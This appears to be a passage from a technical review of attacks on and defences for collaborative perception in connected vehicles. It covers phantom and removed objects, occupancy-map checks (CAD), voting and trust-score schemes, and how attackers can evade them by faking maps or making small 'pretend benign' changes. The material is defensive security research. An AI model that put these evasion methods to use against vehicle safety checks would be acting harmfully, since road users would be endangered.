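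Zhang and colleagues counted an addition as successful if any detected box overlapped the target at all. Their figures for adding objects depend on this lenient criterion, except in late fusion, where the attacker sends the box it wants. Suppose the attacker wants a false car 4.5 metres long and 2 metres wide, and the detector reports one of the same size 4 metres too far forward. The two boxes share 1 square metre of the 17 they jointly cover, for an IoU of 0.06. This would count as a success, although Tu and colleagues would have required an IoU above 0.7.

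Most of the false boxes were better placed than that. The average IoU with the target was 0.55 in early fusion and 0.46 in intermediate fusion, counting failures as zero. A phantom a metre or two out of place can still stop a car, so the lenient criterion probably doesn't exaggerate the danger much. The detector's low confidence is a bigger caveat for early fusion. It averaged 0.38, compared with 0.71 in intermediate fusion, so a car that ignores low-confidence boxes would ignore some of these phantoms.

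The criterion for removal is strict, because the attack fails if even one box overlaps the object at all. It would therefore not count an attack that moves the object but leaves it in the list. Later attacks, such as the one Zhang and colleagues published in 2026, aim at these smaller changes.

Honest vehicles still made the attacks less successful if they were close to the target. In early fusion, adding an object succeeded in 97.0% of cases when the attacker was within 10 metres of the target and no honest vehicle was, and in 70.2% when the positions were reversed. For removal, the rates were 98.3% and 66.7%. The closer vehicle contributes more of the points at the target because its LiDAR puts more beams there.

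In intermediate fusion, removal succeeded in at least 97.9% of cases for every combination of distances. This is much worse for the victim than the 2021 experiment would suggest, since six vehicles in that experiment kept most of their accuracy despite one attacker. The two measures differ, but a high score for the whole scene doesn't protect the car if the one missing object is in its path. Zhang and colleagues report no test of their attack against an adversarially trained network, so it remains unclear whether the training that worked so well in 2021 would stop an attack concentrated on one place.

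The attacks also worked on pedestrians and cyclists after the researchers added both to the simulation and retrained the networks. Pedestrians were the easiest to remove because they reflect few LiDAR points and the detector often has low confidence in them even without an attack. A second attacker added only about 5 percentage points to the success rate in early fusion and 2 in intermediate fusion, since one was usually enough.

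### Recordings from three real cars

Zhang and colleagues also collected data at Mcity, the University of Michigan's mock town for testing connected and automated vehicles. They drove three Lincoln MKZs fitted with LiDAR, satellite positioning and V2X radios, and used several ordinary vehicles as objects to detect. The three cars served as the victim, the attacker and an honest collaborator. The team recorded eight five-second attack scenarios, four for adding a vehicle and four for removing one.

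The driving, sensor data and radio traces were real, but the attacks were emulated, so no car on the test track braked for a phantom object or hit a vehicle it had failed to detect. The researchers altered the recorded data, ran the fusion and detection on it, and examined how Baidu Apollo, an open-source driving system, responded.

In one scene, the victim turns right on a green light while the attacker waits on another road more than 30 metres away. At that distance, too few of the attacker's LiDAR beams reach the road in front of the victim for the attacker to fake a convincing car there in early fusion. The attacker instead adds a false moving car whose path crosses the victim's. The car appeared in 76% of the frames, and Apollo stopped to give way to it. In intermediate fusion, the attacker could place a false obstacle directly in front of the victim, and it appeared in 92% of the frames.

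In another scene, the victim is pulling out of a parking place as a car approaches from behind. The attacker, in another lane, removes the approaching car. In early fusion, the removal worked for the first 45 frames and failed for the last 5, when the car had moved further from the attacker. The victim detected the car too late, and Apollo reported a collision. In intermediate fusion, the car was missing from 96% of the frames.

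Across all eight scenarios, the early-fusion attack added objects in 87% of frames and removed them in 79%. The intermediate-fusion attack added them in 92% and removed them in 95%. These rates are close to those in simulation, which suggests that the attacks don't depend on unrealistically clean simulated scans. The team chose scenes in which a false or missing vehicle would be dangerous, so the rates are not estimates for ordinary traffic. Recordings also can't show how other drivers would have reacted when the victim stopped.

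Zhang and colleagues released code for repeating the main simulated attacks and the paper's defence, which compares detections with shared maps of free ground. The release did not include the Mcity case studies or the rerun of the 2021 attack, so outsiders can check the success rates in simulation more easily than Apollo's responses or the figure of 56 false detections per frame.

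## Checking detections against shared maps of free space

The attacks in the last section change what the ego vehicle's neural network detects, but they don't change the honest vehicles' LiDAR scans. A car removed from the detections still reflects laser light, and the road under a false car is still empty in every honest scan. Zhang and colleagues use this in Collaborative Anomaly Detection (CAD), the defence they propose alongside the attacks. Each vehicle uses geometry and clustering, instead of an object detector, to work out from its own scan which ground is free and which is occupied, then broadcasts the result. The ego vehicle checks its detections against everyone's maps, and an attacker can falsify only its own.

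### Building and merging the maps

An occupancy map marks each part of the ground as free, occupied or unknown. To make one, a vehicle removes off-road points and ground points from its scan, much as in the neighbour-scan defence. It then groups the remaining points into clusters, one per object, and marks the smallest convex shape around each cluster as occupied.

To find free ground, the software divides the surroundings into 360 one-degree sectors. Each laser in a spinning LiDAR traces a ring on the road, and these rings divide the sectors into cells. The software marks a run of cells as free if they contain only ground points and no object point lies over them. Everything else is unknown, including the shadows behind objects and all ground more than 50 metres from the sensor, where points are sparse.

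A finished map is about 10 kilobytes. Sending it took about 10 milliseconds, and the whole check took 92 milliseconds, slightly less than one LiDAR sweep. But the transmission time comes from recorded 5G network traces. Under the limit of about 2,000 bytes per message from 5GAA's simulation, each car would need five messages per sweep just to send its map. A receiver of European object messages could derive a coarser map from the perception regions they already contain.

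The vehicles don't scan at the same time, so each map also includes the motion of every object in it. The ego vehicle uses this motion to shift the occupied regions to where they should be at the time of its own latest scan. Without this step, a car 2 metres wide that moved 1.4 metres between two scans would leave 2.8 square metres marked free in one map and occupied in the other, even without an attacker.

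The ego vehicle can now compare the maps. Let $O_i$ and $F_i$ be the occupied and free ground in vehicle $i$'s map, where the ego vehicle is number 0. The conflicted ground is

$$C = \bigcup_{i,j} \,(O_i \cap F_j).$$

The ego vehicle ignores very small conflicts, since maps never line up perfectly, and raises a conflict alarm for larger ones. It then merges the maps into one:

$$F' = F_0 \cup \Big(\bigcup_{i \ge 1} F_i - C - O_0\Big), \qquad O' = O_0 \cup \Big(\bigcup_{i \ge 1} O_i - C - F_0\Big).$$

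The ego vehicle keeps its own map whole and adds what the others report, except where they contradict its map or each other. Where it can't see the ground and the others disagree, it marks the ground as unknown.

Finally, the ego vehicle tests its detections against the merged map. If $y$ is one detected box and $Y$ is the ground inside all the boxes, the two alarm areas are

$$A_{\text{false}} = \bigcup_{y} \,(y \cap F'), \qquad A_{\text{missing}} = \bigcup_{o \in O'} (o - Y).$$

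The check raises an alarm in two cases. If the detector reports an object where the map shows free space, someone may have added the object. If the map shows occupied ground but the detector has drawn no box there, someone may have removed an object. In both cases, the conflicting area must reach a minimum size. The 2024 paper doesn't specify that size, but Zhang and colleagues set it at about 2.7 square metres in their 2026 follow-up.

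### A false car around the corner

Suppose the ego vehicle is about to turn into a side street, and a parked van blocks its view of the first few metres. An insider makes the ego vehicle's detector report a stationary car there, 4.5 metres long and 2 metres wide. An honest car waiting further down the side street has a clear view of the spot.

The false car covers 9 square metres, all of them unknown in the ego vehicle's own map. In the honest car's map, 8 of them are free and the ninth falls in a gap between rings. If the insider's map leaves the spot unknown, there is no conflict, and the merged map marks those 8 square metres as free. The false car's box overlaps all 8, which exceeds the threshold of 2.7, so the ego vehicle raises a false-object alarm.

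The insider could instead mark the spot as occupied. Then $C$ contains the 8 square metres on which the insider and the honest car disagree, and the merged map leaves them out. The box now lies on unknown ground, so the false-object alarm doesn't go off. The ego vehicle still gets a conflict alarm, so it knows that two collaborators disagree, but it can't tell from the alarm whether there is a car around the corner.

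This trick would fail without the van, because the ego vehicle's own map would then show the ground as free, and no one else can override that map.

### How many attacks CAD detects

Zhang and colleagues tested CAD on the same simulated scenarios as their attacks. They assumed that the attacker fakes its map to avoid conflicts, so comparing maps did not help, and CAD had to rely on checking detections against the merged map.

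| Attack | Alarm at the target | True positive rate, shared maps | True positive rate, ego vehicle's map only | False positive rate, shared maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early fusion, adding | 83.8% | 80.9% | 71.7% | 2.0% |
| Early fusion, removing | 81.2% | 38.0% | 24.0% | 5.6% |
| Intermediate fusion, adding | 83.4% | 80.1% | 70.4% | 2.0% |
| Intermediate fusion, removing | 83.6% | 42.5% | 28.7% | 2.2% |
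| Late fusion, adding | 80.8% | 84.8% | 78.1% | 2.7% |

The first column of figures is the share of attack scenarios in which CAD raised an alarm at the place under attack. The other rates cover the whole scene. The true positive rate is the share of all real anomalies, including the object detector's ordinary mistakes as well as attacks, that raised an alarm. The false positive rate is the share of normal cases that raised one. According to Zhang and colleagues, the true positive rates for removal are low mainly because of objects beyond the range of the maps that the object detector missed without any attack. The low rates therefore don't mean that CAD misses most removal attacks.

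The paper's abstract claims a higher detection rate for CAD, 91.5% with 3% false positives, and the USENIX publication page repeats this. The body of the final version gives "around 90%" in one place and the table's 81 to 84% in another, without explaining the difference. The artifact appendix, which lists what outsiders should be able to reproduce, gives the 3% but not the 91.5%, and refers to the results table.

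A likely explanation is that the table divides by all scenarios, including those in which the attack failed and left nothing to detect. For example, adding an object in early fusion succeeded in 86.0% of scenarios, and CAD raised an alarm in 83.8%. If every alarm was for a successful attack, CAD caught 97% of the successful attacks. The same calculation gives 91.6% for the four early and intermediate fusion attacks combined, and 89.5% with late fusion included. These results are close to the two unexplained figures, but Zhang and colleagues don't show how they calculated those figures. The 3% is also too low for removal in early fusion, where the table has 5.6%.

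Even a 2% false positive rate could mean frequent alarms. The paper doesn't define a normal case precisely, but if it is one correctly handled object in one frame, a car that detects 20 objects ten times a second would have about four false alarms every second. Most of the false alarms in the test came from boxes badly placed on real objects, but a car still couldn't brake for each one. It would have to respond only to alarms in its path, or to those that last several frames.

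Zhang and colleagues also ran CAD on the eight attack recordings from Mcity, where it had a true positive rate of 85.3% and a false positive rate of 2.6%. In the right-turn scene, the attacker added a fake car in the victim's blind spot, but the honest car could see that the road there was empty and exposed the fake car when it was 15 metres from the victim. In the parking scene, CAD raised an alarm 2.1 seconds before the collision because the victim's own scan contained a cluster of points with no box around it. On average, the alarms came 1.5 seconds before a collision or hard braking. A car at 60 km/h covers 25 metres in that time, and Sato and colleagues put the braking distance at that speed at 20 metres, which would leave about a third of a second to react.

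CAD tests the resulting detections, so it doesn't depend on how the attacker makes the false data. This gives it an advantage over defences that look for signs of forgery in the data itself. One of these is CARLO, an earlier detector for LiDAR spoofing, which checks for laser beams that pass through what should be a solid object. CARLO detected the early-fusion attack with a true positive rate of 77.7% when the attacker used physically impossible points. Without those points, the attack still succeeded more than 70% of the time, and CARLO did little better than guessing.

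### What the neighbours add

The ego vehicle can run the check with only its own map, and the table shows that this already finds most of the anomalies when an attacker adds an object. Shared maps raise the true positive rate by 7 to 10 percentage points for added objects and about 14 points for removed ones. In early fusion, for instance, the rate for removed objects rises from 24.0% to 38.0%.

An older framework, MDS, similarly checks detections against each car's own map and then takes a majority vote among the cars. Zhang and colleagues found that its true positive rate was 9 to 15 percentage points lower than CAD's. They also point out that the vote does not help if the attacker sends false data only to the victim, because the other cars then have nothing to report.

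The rates include ordinary mistakes all over the scene, so these gains don't directly measure improvement in detecting attacks. The paper also doesn't report how often the ego vehicle's map alone raised an alarm at the attacker's target. The victim could often see the nearby targets itself, so neighbours may help more at a blind corner than they did on average.

An attacker can also remove the gains by contradicting the honest neighbours' maps everywhere, as in the side-street example, which turns the ground they cover into unknown ground. Zhang and colleagues give the rates with only the ego vehicle's map as the lower bound for this case. They reply that so many conflicts would make it obvious that an attacker is present. This is true, but the ego vehicle would still lose its check on the places it can't see.

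### Gaps in the coverage

CAD can catch an attack only if at least one honest vehicle sees the affected area. Zhang and colleagues consider this a small problem near the victim, because honest maps covered 95.6% of the ground within 30 metres of it and 99.9% within 10 metres. But if the 95.6% figure applies to the whole 30-metre circle, which has an area of about 2,800 square metres, then about 120 square metres were uncovered. That is enough space for a dozen false cars, and the attacker can choose where to put them.

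The shared maps can even help an attacker choose where to put a false object. In *Learning Mutual View Information Graph for Adaptive Adversarial Collaborative Perception*, Tao, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to predict from recent maps which places the honest vehicles would see poorly two frames later. They tested it on Zhang and colleagues' scenarios. CAD had detected 83.5% of false objects from the original attack, but only 32.0% when the attacker picked the spot this way, and its false positive rate rose from 0.8% to 9.1%. Detection of removed objects fell less, from 90.1% to 78.2%. This makes sense because an attacker can put a false car anywhere but can't choose where a real one is, and an honest vehicle's LiDAR has usually recorded the real one.

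Additional attackers also reduce coverage because fewer maps come from honest vehicles. A second attacker lowered the true positive rate by 5 points on average.

### Pedestrians and timing errors

CAD measures anomalies by area, which makes pedestrians harder to protect than cars. A standing pedestrian covers perhaps a quarter of a square metre, so CAD could never raise an alarm for one with a threshold of 2.7 square metres. It has to use a much lower threshold, and small errors in the maps then trigger false alarms. In the tests with pedestrians, the true positive rates were about the same as for cars, at 78.4% for adding and 38.2% for removing, but the false positive rates rose to 14.5% and 13.9%. For cyclists, the false positive rates were 6.5% and 6.2%. The paper swaps the labels of the true and false positive rates, but its discussion makes clear which is which. The threshold also lets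 an attacker move a real object slightly without raising an alarm, as the 2026 follow-up does.

Timing errors hurt CAD's detection more than small position errors do. Zhang and colleagues tested CAD with the same random delays they used to test the attacks. Without the step that aligns the maps, the true positive rate was only 35% for added objects and 15% for removed ones. Aligning the maps raised these rates to 60% and 40%. They describe this as close to the result with perfectly timed data. That is true for removed objects, but the rate for added objects had been about 80%.

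Random position errors of up to 0.2 metres reduce performance by only 3.1 points. An attack on a vehicle's positioning, which the paper excludes, could cause a much larger error. The 4.2-metre error measured in the SLAMSpoof road tests would shift a map by almost the length of a car.

### When the ego vehicle's own map is wrong

The merging formulas give the ego vehicle's map priority over all the others. Zhang and colleagues make one exception, for when a separate detector has found that the ego vehicle's sensors are under attack. This priority stops an insider from overruling what the ego vehicle's own sensors can detect. It also means that CAD can't, by itself, correct an ego vehicle whose LiDAR is being spoofed. This limitation follows from the formulas, but the experiments don't test it because the paper excludes LiDAR spoofing from its threat model.

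In the open crosswalk example, a laser removes the pedestrian's points from the ego vehicle's scan. The simplest version of the map marks ground as free in each direction up to the nearest object point, so without her points, the ground she is standing on is marked free. The second car's map still marks that ground as occupied, but the ego vehicle's map takes precedence, so she disappears from the merged map. If the detector still reports her because of the second car's data, her box lies on free ground, and if the threshold is low enough for pedestrians, CAD marks this correct detection as a possible fake.

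A phantom car created by the laser causes the opposite mistake. The ego vehicle's map marks the phantom's location as occupied, so a box around it raises no false-object alarm. If the honest neighbours' data lead the detector to ignore the phantom, CAD wrongly raises a missing-object alarm.

In both cases the ego vehicle could still get a conflict alarm, because its map disagrees with its neighbour's. But Zhang and colleagues trust the ego vehicle's data, so their rule treats the other vehicle as the attacker and would blame an honest neighbour here. *Adversarial Trust Poisoning in Vehicular Collaborative Perception* (2026) describes how an attacker can also cause this mistake deliberately with a physical object.

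The neighbour-scan defence against LiDAR spoofing relies on the opposite assumption, that the neighbour's data can be trusted. When a car's own sensors conflict with that data, the two defences lead to opposite conclusions, so the car can't simply run both. It first has to determine which source is wrong.

CAD leaves that decision to existing spoofing detectors. The paper cites two, CARLO and LIFE, the second of which compares LiDAR with camera images. In tests with fabricated data, LIFE had a false positive rate of about 26%, and CARLO failed once the false points obeyed the laws of physics. Those tests didn't involve lasers, so they don't measure how well either detector would protect CAD. If the detector misses the attack, the corrupted map keeps its priority.

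If the car slowed down for every conflict in its path, the pedestrian would be protected as long as the conflict alarm was sensitive enough to detect her. But any insider could then stop the car by marking the road ahead as occupied.

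## Voting and trust scores among vehicles

When two collaborators disagree about whether a pedestrian is standing behind a van, out of the ego vehicle's sight, CAD marks that area as unknown. Other defences attempt attribution, or deciding which source is wrong. Comparing two reports can reveal an error, but not which source made it. Hallyburton and Pajic (2025) point out in *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE* that when only some vehicles report an object, either those vehicles are reporting a false object or the others have missed a real one.

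### How many vehicles a majority needs

The simplest method is a majority vote among the vehicles that can see the place. Suppose $n$ vehicles vote and $f$ of them are dishonest. There are only two possible answers, pedestrian or free ground, so the dishonest vehicles all give the same wrong answer even if they have never communicated. The honest vehicles win only if they outnumber the dishonest ones:

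$$n - f > f, \quad\text{so}\quad n \ge 2f + 1.$$

A vote among three vehicles therefore tolerates one liar, and a vote among five tolerates two.

Vehicles that can't see the place don't count towards $n$. Suppose five vehicles are in radio range and two are dishonest. If all five can see behind the van, the honest vehicles win by three votes to two. If a bus blocks the view of one honest vehicle, the vote is tied. If it blocks the view of two, the attackers win by two votes to one, and the ego vehicle treats the only honest voter as dishonest. An attacker can look for such places in advance, as Tao and colleagues showed.

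Honest vehicles can also vote wrongly because of ordinary detection errors. Suppose each honest vehicle has a 90% chance of detecting the pedestrian, independently of the others. With one liar among three voters, both honest vehicles must detect her for the vote to be correct, which happens 81% of the time. With two liars among five, all three honest vehicles must detect her, which happens 73% of the time. With one liar among five, the vote is correct 95% of the time, because one honest vehicle can miss her without changing the result.

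The formula also assumes that every vote comes from a different vehicle, which isn't true if one attacker can vote under several identities.

A defence can tolerate more vehicles that send false data if it treats one reference as more reliable than the other sources, as CAD does with the ego vehicle's own map. The defences below differ mainly in their choice of reference.

### ROBOSAC: groups that agree with the ego vehicle

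ROBOSAC, the intermediate-fusion method that Li, Fang and colleagues (2023) present in *Among Us*, uses the ego vehicle's own detections as the reference. The ego vehicle first runs its detector on its own data, then runs it again after adding feature maps from a random group of collaborators. If the two sets of boxes are similar enough, it accepts the group. Otherwise it draws another group, and if no group passes within a fixed number of draws, it uses only its own detections.

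If a share $\eta$ of the collaborators are attackers and each group has $s$ members, the probability of drawing at least one group without attackers in $N$ draws is

$$p = 1 - \left[1 - (1-\eta)^s\right]^N.$$

Solving for $N$ gives the number of draws needed:

$$N = \left\lceil \frac{\ln(1-p)}{\ln\left[1-(1-\eta)^s\right]} \right\rceil.$$

With one attacker among five collaborators, $\eta$ is 0.2. A group of three is then free of attackers with probability $0.8^3$, or 0.512, and the ego vehicle needs seven tries for a 99% chance of drawing at least one such group.

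The formula overestimates the chance of success for small teams because it treats each pick within a draw as independent. Suppose the ego vehicle wants four honest collaborators out of the same five. By the formula, each draw has a 41% chance of success, and nine draws are needed for a 99% chance overall. But only one of the five possible groups of four leaves out the attacker, so the true chance is 20% per draw and 87% over nine draws. Li and colleagues measured 89%. Trying the five groups one after another would have guaranteed success within five draws.

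They tested ROBOSAC on 100 frames from one scene of V2X-Sim, a simulated dataset, with the ego vehicle and five collaborators. These are the AP scores at an IoU threshold of 0.5:

| Data used by the ego vehicle | AP |
|---|---|
| Five collaborators, one of them an attacker, no defence | 39.7 |
| Its own data only | 63.5 |
| ROBOSAC, groups of three, up to seven draws | 77.3 |
| Three honest collaborators | 78.0 |
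| Five honest collaborators | 81.3 |

Without a defence, the ego vehicle performed much worse than it would have alone. ROBOSAC recovered nearly all the benefit of three honest collaborators. It also worked better against different attack algorithms than adversarial training. A network trained against one algorithm scored 75.6 against that algorithm and 43.2 against another, while ROBOSAC scored 77.9 and 74.5.

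Each draw requires another run of the detector, which took 27 milliseconds, on top of 17 milliseconds for the ego vehicle's own detections. Li and colleagues had time for seven draws because their data had five frames a second. A LiDAR that completes ten sweeps a second leaves time for only three. With three draws, ROBOSAC found an honest group in 77% of frames, and AP fell to 74.8.

The formula also requires the share of attackers. If this is unknown, ROBOSAC first trusts every vehicle, then tries smaller groups until one passes. In the tests, this gave a good estimate within about three frames, but Li and colleagues assume that the share stays fixed, which is unlikely in moving traffic.

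Using the ego vehicle as the reference can penalize useful data. An honest collaborator is most useful when it reports objects that the ego vehicle can't see, but each such object makes its boxes less similar to the ego vehicle's. A strict threshold can therefore reject good data, but loosening it lets more false data through.

### LUCIA: weighting collaborators by their features

Some defences examine each collaborator's data instead of testing groups. MADE (Zhao, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) tests each collaborator by measuring how well its detections match the reference and how well a trained model can reconstruct the shared features.

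LUCIA reduces the influence of suspicious collaborators without excluding them. *From Threat to Trust* (Wang, Muller and colleagues, USENIX Security 2025) presented it together with an object-removal attack called SOMBRA. Both use attention, a step in many fusion networks that weights each vehicle's features at each place on the map by how relevant they appear to be.

Attention can give an attacker more influence than a plain average would. In an average of four vehicles' feature maps, the attacker's map has a weight of 0.25. With attention, it might have a weight of 0.7 at the cell where a pedestrian is standing, while the three honest vehicles' maps have 0.1 each (illustrative figures). SOMBRA exploits this weighting to make the detector miss real objects.

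LUCIA measures how far each vehicle's features are from the others', gives outliers a low trust score, and uses the scores to adjust the attention weights. Suppose an attacker has a weight of 0.7 and a trust score of 0.1, while three honest vehicles each have a weight of 0.1 and a trust score of 0.9. Multiplying weight by trust gives 0.07 for the attacker and 0.09 for each honest vehicle. After the weights are rescaled to add up to 1, the attacker's share falls from 70% to 21%.

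### When several vehicles attack

LUCIA compares each vehicle with the rest of the group, so additional attackers can shift the reference. Suppose five vehicles share features, all the honest maps are identical, and all the false maps are identical but at a distance of 1 from the honest ones. A single attacker's average distance from the other four vehicles is 1, while an honest vehicle's is 0.25. With two attackers, the averages are 0.75 and 0.5, so the difference is much smaller. With three, an attacker's average falls to 0.5 and an honest vehicle's rises to 0.75, which makes the honest vehicles the outliers.

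He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GLST*, tested this problem with an attack called Pretend Benign. It keeps the features nearly normal where objects are obvious and concentrates its changes where the ego vehicle is uncertain. With one attacker, false detections rose only from 0.87 to 2.65 per frame, compared with 29.81 for a standard attack. AP without an attack was 91. Under attack, again at an IoU threshold of 0.5, it was:

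| Attackers | No defence | ROBOSAC | LUCIA | GLST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37 | 49 | 85 | 82 |
| 2 | 22 | 75 | 25 | 79 |
| 3 | 17 | 66 | 13 | 67 |
| 4 | 9 | 50 | 11 | 67 |

LUCIA was the best defence against one attacker but nearly useless against two. With two attackers, it gave honest vehicles an average trust score of 0.68 and attackers 0.62, a difference so small that the attackers kept almost all their influence. With three attackers, the result was worse than with no defence.

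ROBOSAC did better against two attackers than against one, and He and colleagues don't explain why. A single Pretend Benign attacker may change the detections too little for them to fail the comparison with the ego vehicle's own detections.

GLST, a defence by He and colleagues, combines three trust scores. The first, weighted 30%, compares whole feature maps, much as LUCIA does. The second, weighted 50%, covers only places where the ego vehicle's features are strong but its detector is uncertain. It measures how far each vehicle's features there differ from a weighted average, or from the ego vehicle's features if there are three or fewer vehicles. The third, weighted 20%, compares the overall pattern of each vehicle's features at those places with the ego vehicle's pattern. With two attackers, GLST's average trust score was 0.32 for honest vehicles and 0.02 for attackers.

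These results are consistent with the majority threshold. Each frame in the test data has at most seven vehicles, so four attackers always outnumber the honest ones. GLST still works because it assumes that the ego vehicle is honest and uses its features as a reference. But with four attackers, at most two honest collaborators remain. The results tables don't include a score for the ego vehicle alone, so it is unclear how much of GLST's 67 comes from collaboration and how much from ignoring nearly all the other vehicles.

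He and colleagues describe GLST as a defence against coordinated attackers, but each attacker in their experiments optimized its changes independently. Attackers that worked together could choose features that support one another and design them to pass GLST's three tests, but the paper reports no experiments on either strategy.

Their attackers also know the victim's network. *Zero-Query Transferable Pretend Benign Attacks with Amortized Online Generation for Cooperative Perception* (2026) describes versions of Pretend Benign that work without access to the victim's model. It also proposes a defence, STTrust, that considers each collaborator's history as well as consistency over time.

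### MATE: who should have seen the object

A collaborator that doesn't report a pedestrian may be lying, or a van may be blocking its view. MATE (Multi-Agent Trust Estimator) uses each sensor's field of view to tell these cases apart. Hallyburton and Pajic designed it for a central computer that receives tracked objects and fields of view from vehicles and roadside sensors. These inputs are closer to the standardized object messages than the feature maps that other methods compare, and the perception regions in the European message could supply a rough field of view.

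MATE gives every sender and every object its own trust score. Two numbers represent each score: $\alpha$ for the evidence in favour and $\beta$ for the evidence against. The average trust is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. A new piece of evidence has a value $v$ between 0 (negative) and 1 (positive) and a confidence $c$, and Bayes' rule gives the update

$$\alpha \leftarrow \alpha + cv, \qquad \beta \leftarrow \beta + c(1-v).$$

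Suppose cars P, Q and R each have $\alpha = 4$ and $\beta = 1$, so each has a trust score of 0.8. P reports a pedestrian, but Q and R have a clear view of the same place and report nothing. A fourth car's view is blocked, so its lack of a report doesn't count. The pedestrian starts with $\alpha = \beta = 1$, which gives a score of 0.5.

MATE updates the object's trust score first, using each car's trust score as the confidence. P's report adds 0.8 to $\alpha$, and the lack of reports from Q and R adds 1.6 to $\beta$. The pedestrian's trust score falls to 1.8/4.4, or 0.41.

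It then updates the cars' trust scores. P gets evidence with a value of 0.41, because it reported an object with that much trust. Q and R get 0.59, because they didn't report it. The confidence is about 0.96, which is 1 minus the variance of the object's score. This one disagreement lowers everyone's trust score. P's falls the most, to 0.74, and Q's and R's fall to 0.77.

Without R, the pedestrian's trust would stay at exactly 0.5, and P and Q would get identical updates. The calculation can't identify the liar when two equally trusted sources disagree. If one source, such as a well-protected roadside unit, starts with more trust, that difference can decide the result. Hallyburton and Pajic point out that this can reduce the number of honest participants needed.

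MATE can also give negative evidence extra weight, so that a sender loses trust faster than it gains it. If values below 0.5 count five times as much against a sender, P's trust falls to 0.53 in the same update, while Q and R stay at 0.77. The paper acknowledges that this weighting is no longer strictly Bayesian. MATE also moves old scores back towards their starting values over time, because an attack can begin at any time.

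Hallyburton and Pajic examined three attacks in CARLA, each with four vehicles or roadside sensors. In the first, one participant reported false objects that didn't move, and MATE removed 94% of the extra tracking error the attack caused. In the second, two of the four reported false objects that moved, and MATE removed 76% of the extra error on average. In the third, one participant left out two real objects. MATE quickly lowered that participant's trust score, though the attack hardly affected the combined picture because the other sensors could see both objects.

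The second result is consistent with the majority rule even though half the participants were dishonest, because the rule applies separately to each object. If two attackers invent different objects, each object has only one supporter and up to three participants that can contradict it. Hallyburton and Pajic acknowledge that attackers who agree on the same false object are harder to catch. MATE also fails where few sensors overlap, because if only one participant can see an area, no other can contradict its report.

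An attacker can also lie about its field of view, which the paper leaves for later work. Hallyburton and Pajic expect such lies to cause disagreements that lower the attacker's trust. That is plausible if the attacker claims to see more than it does. But if it leaves out a pedestrian and reports that the pedestrian's location is outside its view, its message doesn't contradict the other vehicles' reports.

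### PRBI: the previous frame as the reference

ROBOSAC and GLST both fail if the ego vehicle's own data is wrong. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *All Vehicles Can Lie*, therefore treat every vehicle as a possible attacker, including the ego vehicle, whose LiDAR may be under attack. Their method, Pseudo-Random Bayesian Inference (PRBI), compares each frame with the previous one. If the two frames have $a$ and $b$ detected boxes and $M$ of them match, the similarity is

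$$J = \frac{M}{a+b-M}.$$

$J$ was about 0.8 in normal driving and rarely exceeded 0.3 under the attacks Yu and colleagues tested. PRBI flags a possible attack when $J$ falls below 0.35. It then divides the vehicles into two groups, runs the detector on each group's data, and compares both results with the last frame it classified as reliable. A group that passes probably contains no attacker.

The share of groups that pass gives an estimate of the number of attackers. Among $n$ vehicles there are $2^n - 1$ possible groups with at least one member. If $k$ vehicles are attackers, $2^{n-k} - 1$ of these groups are entirely honest. The probability that a random group is all honest is therefore

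$$\frac{2^{n-k}-1}{2^n-1} \approx 2^{-k}.$$

With five vehicles and two attackers, the exact value is 7/31, or 0.226, and the approximation gives 0.25. In a test with random groups, Yu and colleagues observed 0.258 after 29 frames. The estimated number of attackers is then $\log_2(1/0.258)$, or 1.95.

In operation, PRBI groups vehicles by suspicion rather than at random. It puts the most suspicious vehicles, as many as it currently estimates to be attackers, in the first group and the rest in the second. If the estimate is too low, an attacker remains in the second group, that group fails, and the estimate rises. Once the first group contains all the attackers, the second group passes and the estimate falls. Repeating this brings the estimate close to the true number of attackers.

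With five vehicles, PRBI needed an average of 2.5 extra detector runs per frame, compared with 7.1 for ROBOSAC. PRBI identified every attacker, even when four of the five vehicles were malicious. With two attackers, it wrongly excluded 4 to 11% of honest vehicles, depending on the settings.

The estimate takes much longer to settle in larger groups, needing about 100 frames with 15 vehicles and up to 500 with 20. At ten frames a second, 500 frames take 50 seconds, and two cars passing in opposite directions at 50 km/h each would be 1.4 kilometres apart by then. PRBI offers some protection in the meantime, because it uses only vehicles that have passed at least one check.

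The results show that PRBI recovers between 79.4% and 86.9% of the detection precision lost to an attack. The abstract incorrectly describes these figures as percentages of the precision before the attack. With two attackers among five vehicles, for example, one attack lowered AP from 80.73 to 17.02, and PRBI raised it to 68.93. PRBI therefore recovered 81% of the loss and brought AP back to 85% of its original level. The paper's 79.4% for this attack matches the average of the recovered shares at two IoU thresholds.

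Yu and colleagues also say they are the first to use similarity between frames as a defence when no vehicle is trusted. Li and colleagues had already compared frames in ROBOSAC, but to save computing time. This raised the speed from 14.2 to 19.2 frames a second but lowered the success rate from 98% to 85%.

A bigger problem is that the paper claims PRBI works without any prior trust, yet assumes that the first frame is entirely correct. This assumption lets PRBI tolerate four attackers among five vehicles, because it gives the method a correct reference. If a car joins a group that is already under attack, the false detections become its reference. Honest data then looks abnormal, and PRBI could exclude the honest vehicles. The car could use only its own sensors for the first frame, but that would again require trusting the ego vehicle.

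### One false object among many real ones

Most of these defences detect large changes, but an attacker may only need to change one object. Suppose the previous frame had 20 boxes and the detector would normally find all of them again. If an attacker removes one pedestrian, PRBI's similarity score is 19/20, or 0.95, far above the alarm threshold of 0.35. The attacker would have to remove 14 objects or add 38 to set off the alarm. Removing a pedestrian in front of the car therefore significantly affects perception even though the similarity stays high, contrary to what Yu and colleagues argue.

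Li and colleagues recognized the same weakness in ROBOSAC. They warned that future attacks might make small but dangerous changes to the output, though they knew of no such attacks at the time.

*Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths* (2026) tests attacks on one to three objects. For an attack on one object lasting five frames, the results include:

| Defence | Attackers flagged | Honest vehicles flagged | AUC |
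|---|---|---|---|
| ROBOSAC | 1.1% | 1.1% | not given |
| LUCIA | 24.5% | 28.0% | 0.465 |
| MATE | 25.7% | 22.6% | 0.523 |

AUC is the probability that a defence rates a random attacker as more suspicious than a random honest vehicle, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. LUCIA flagged honest vehicles more often than it flagged attackers. An attacker can also cause such mistakes on purpose. MATE's AUC rose only to 0.540 when three objects were attacked instead of one.

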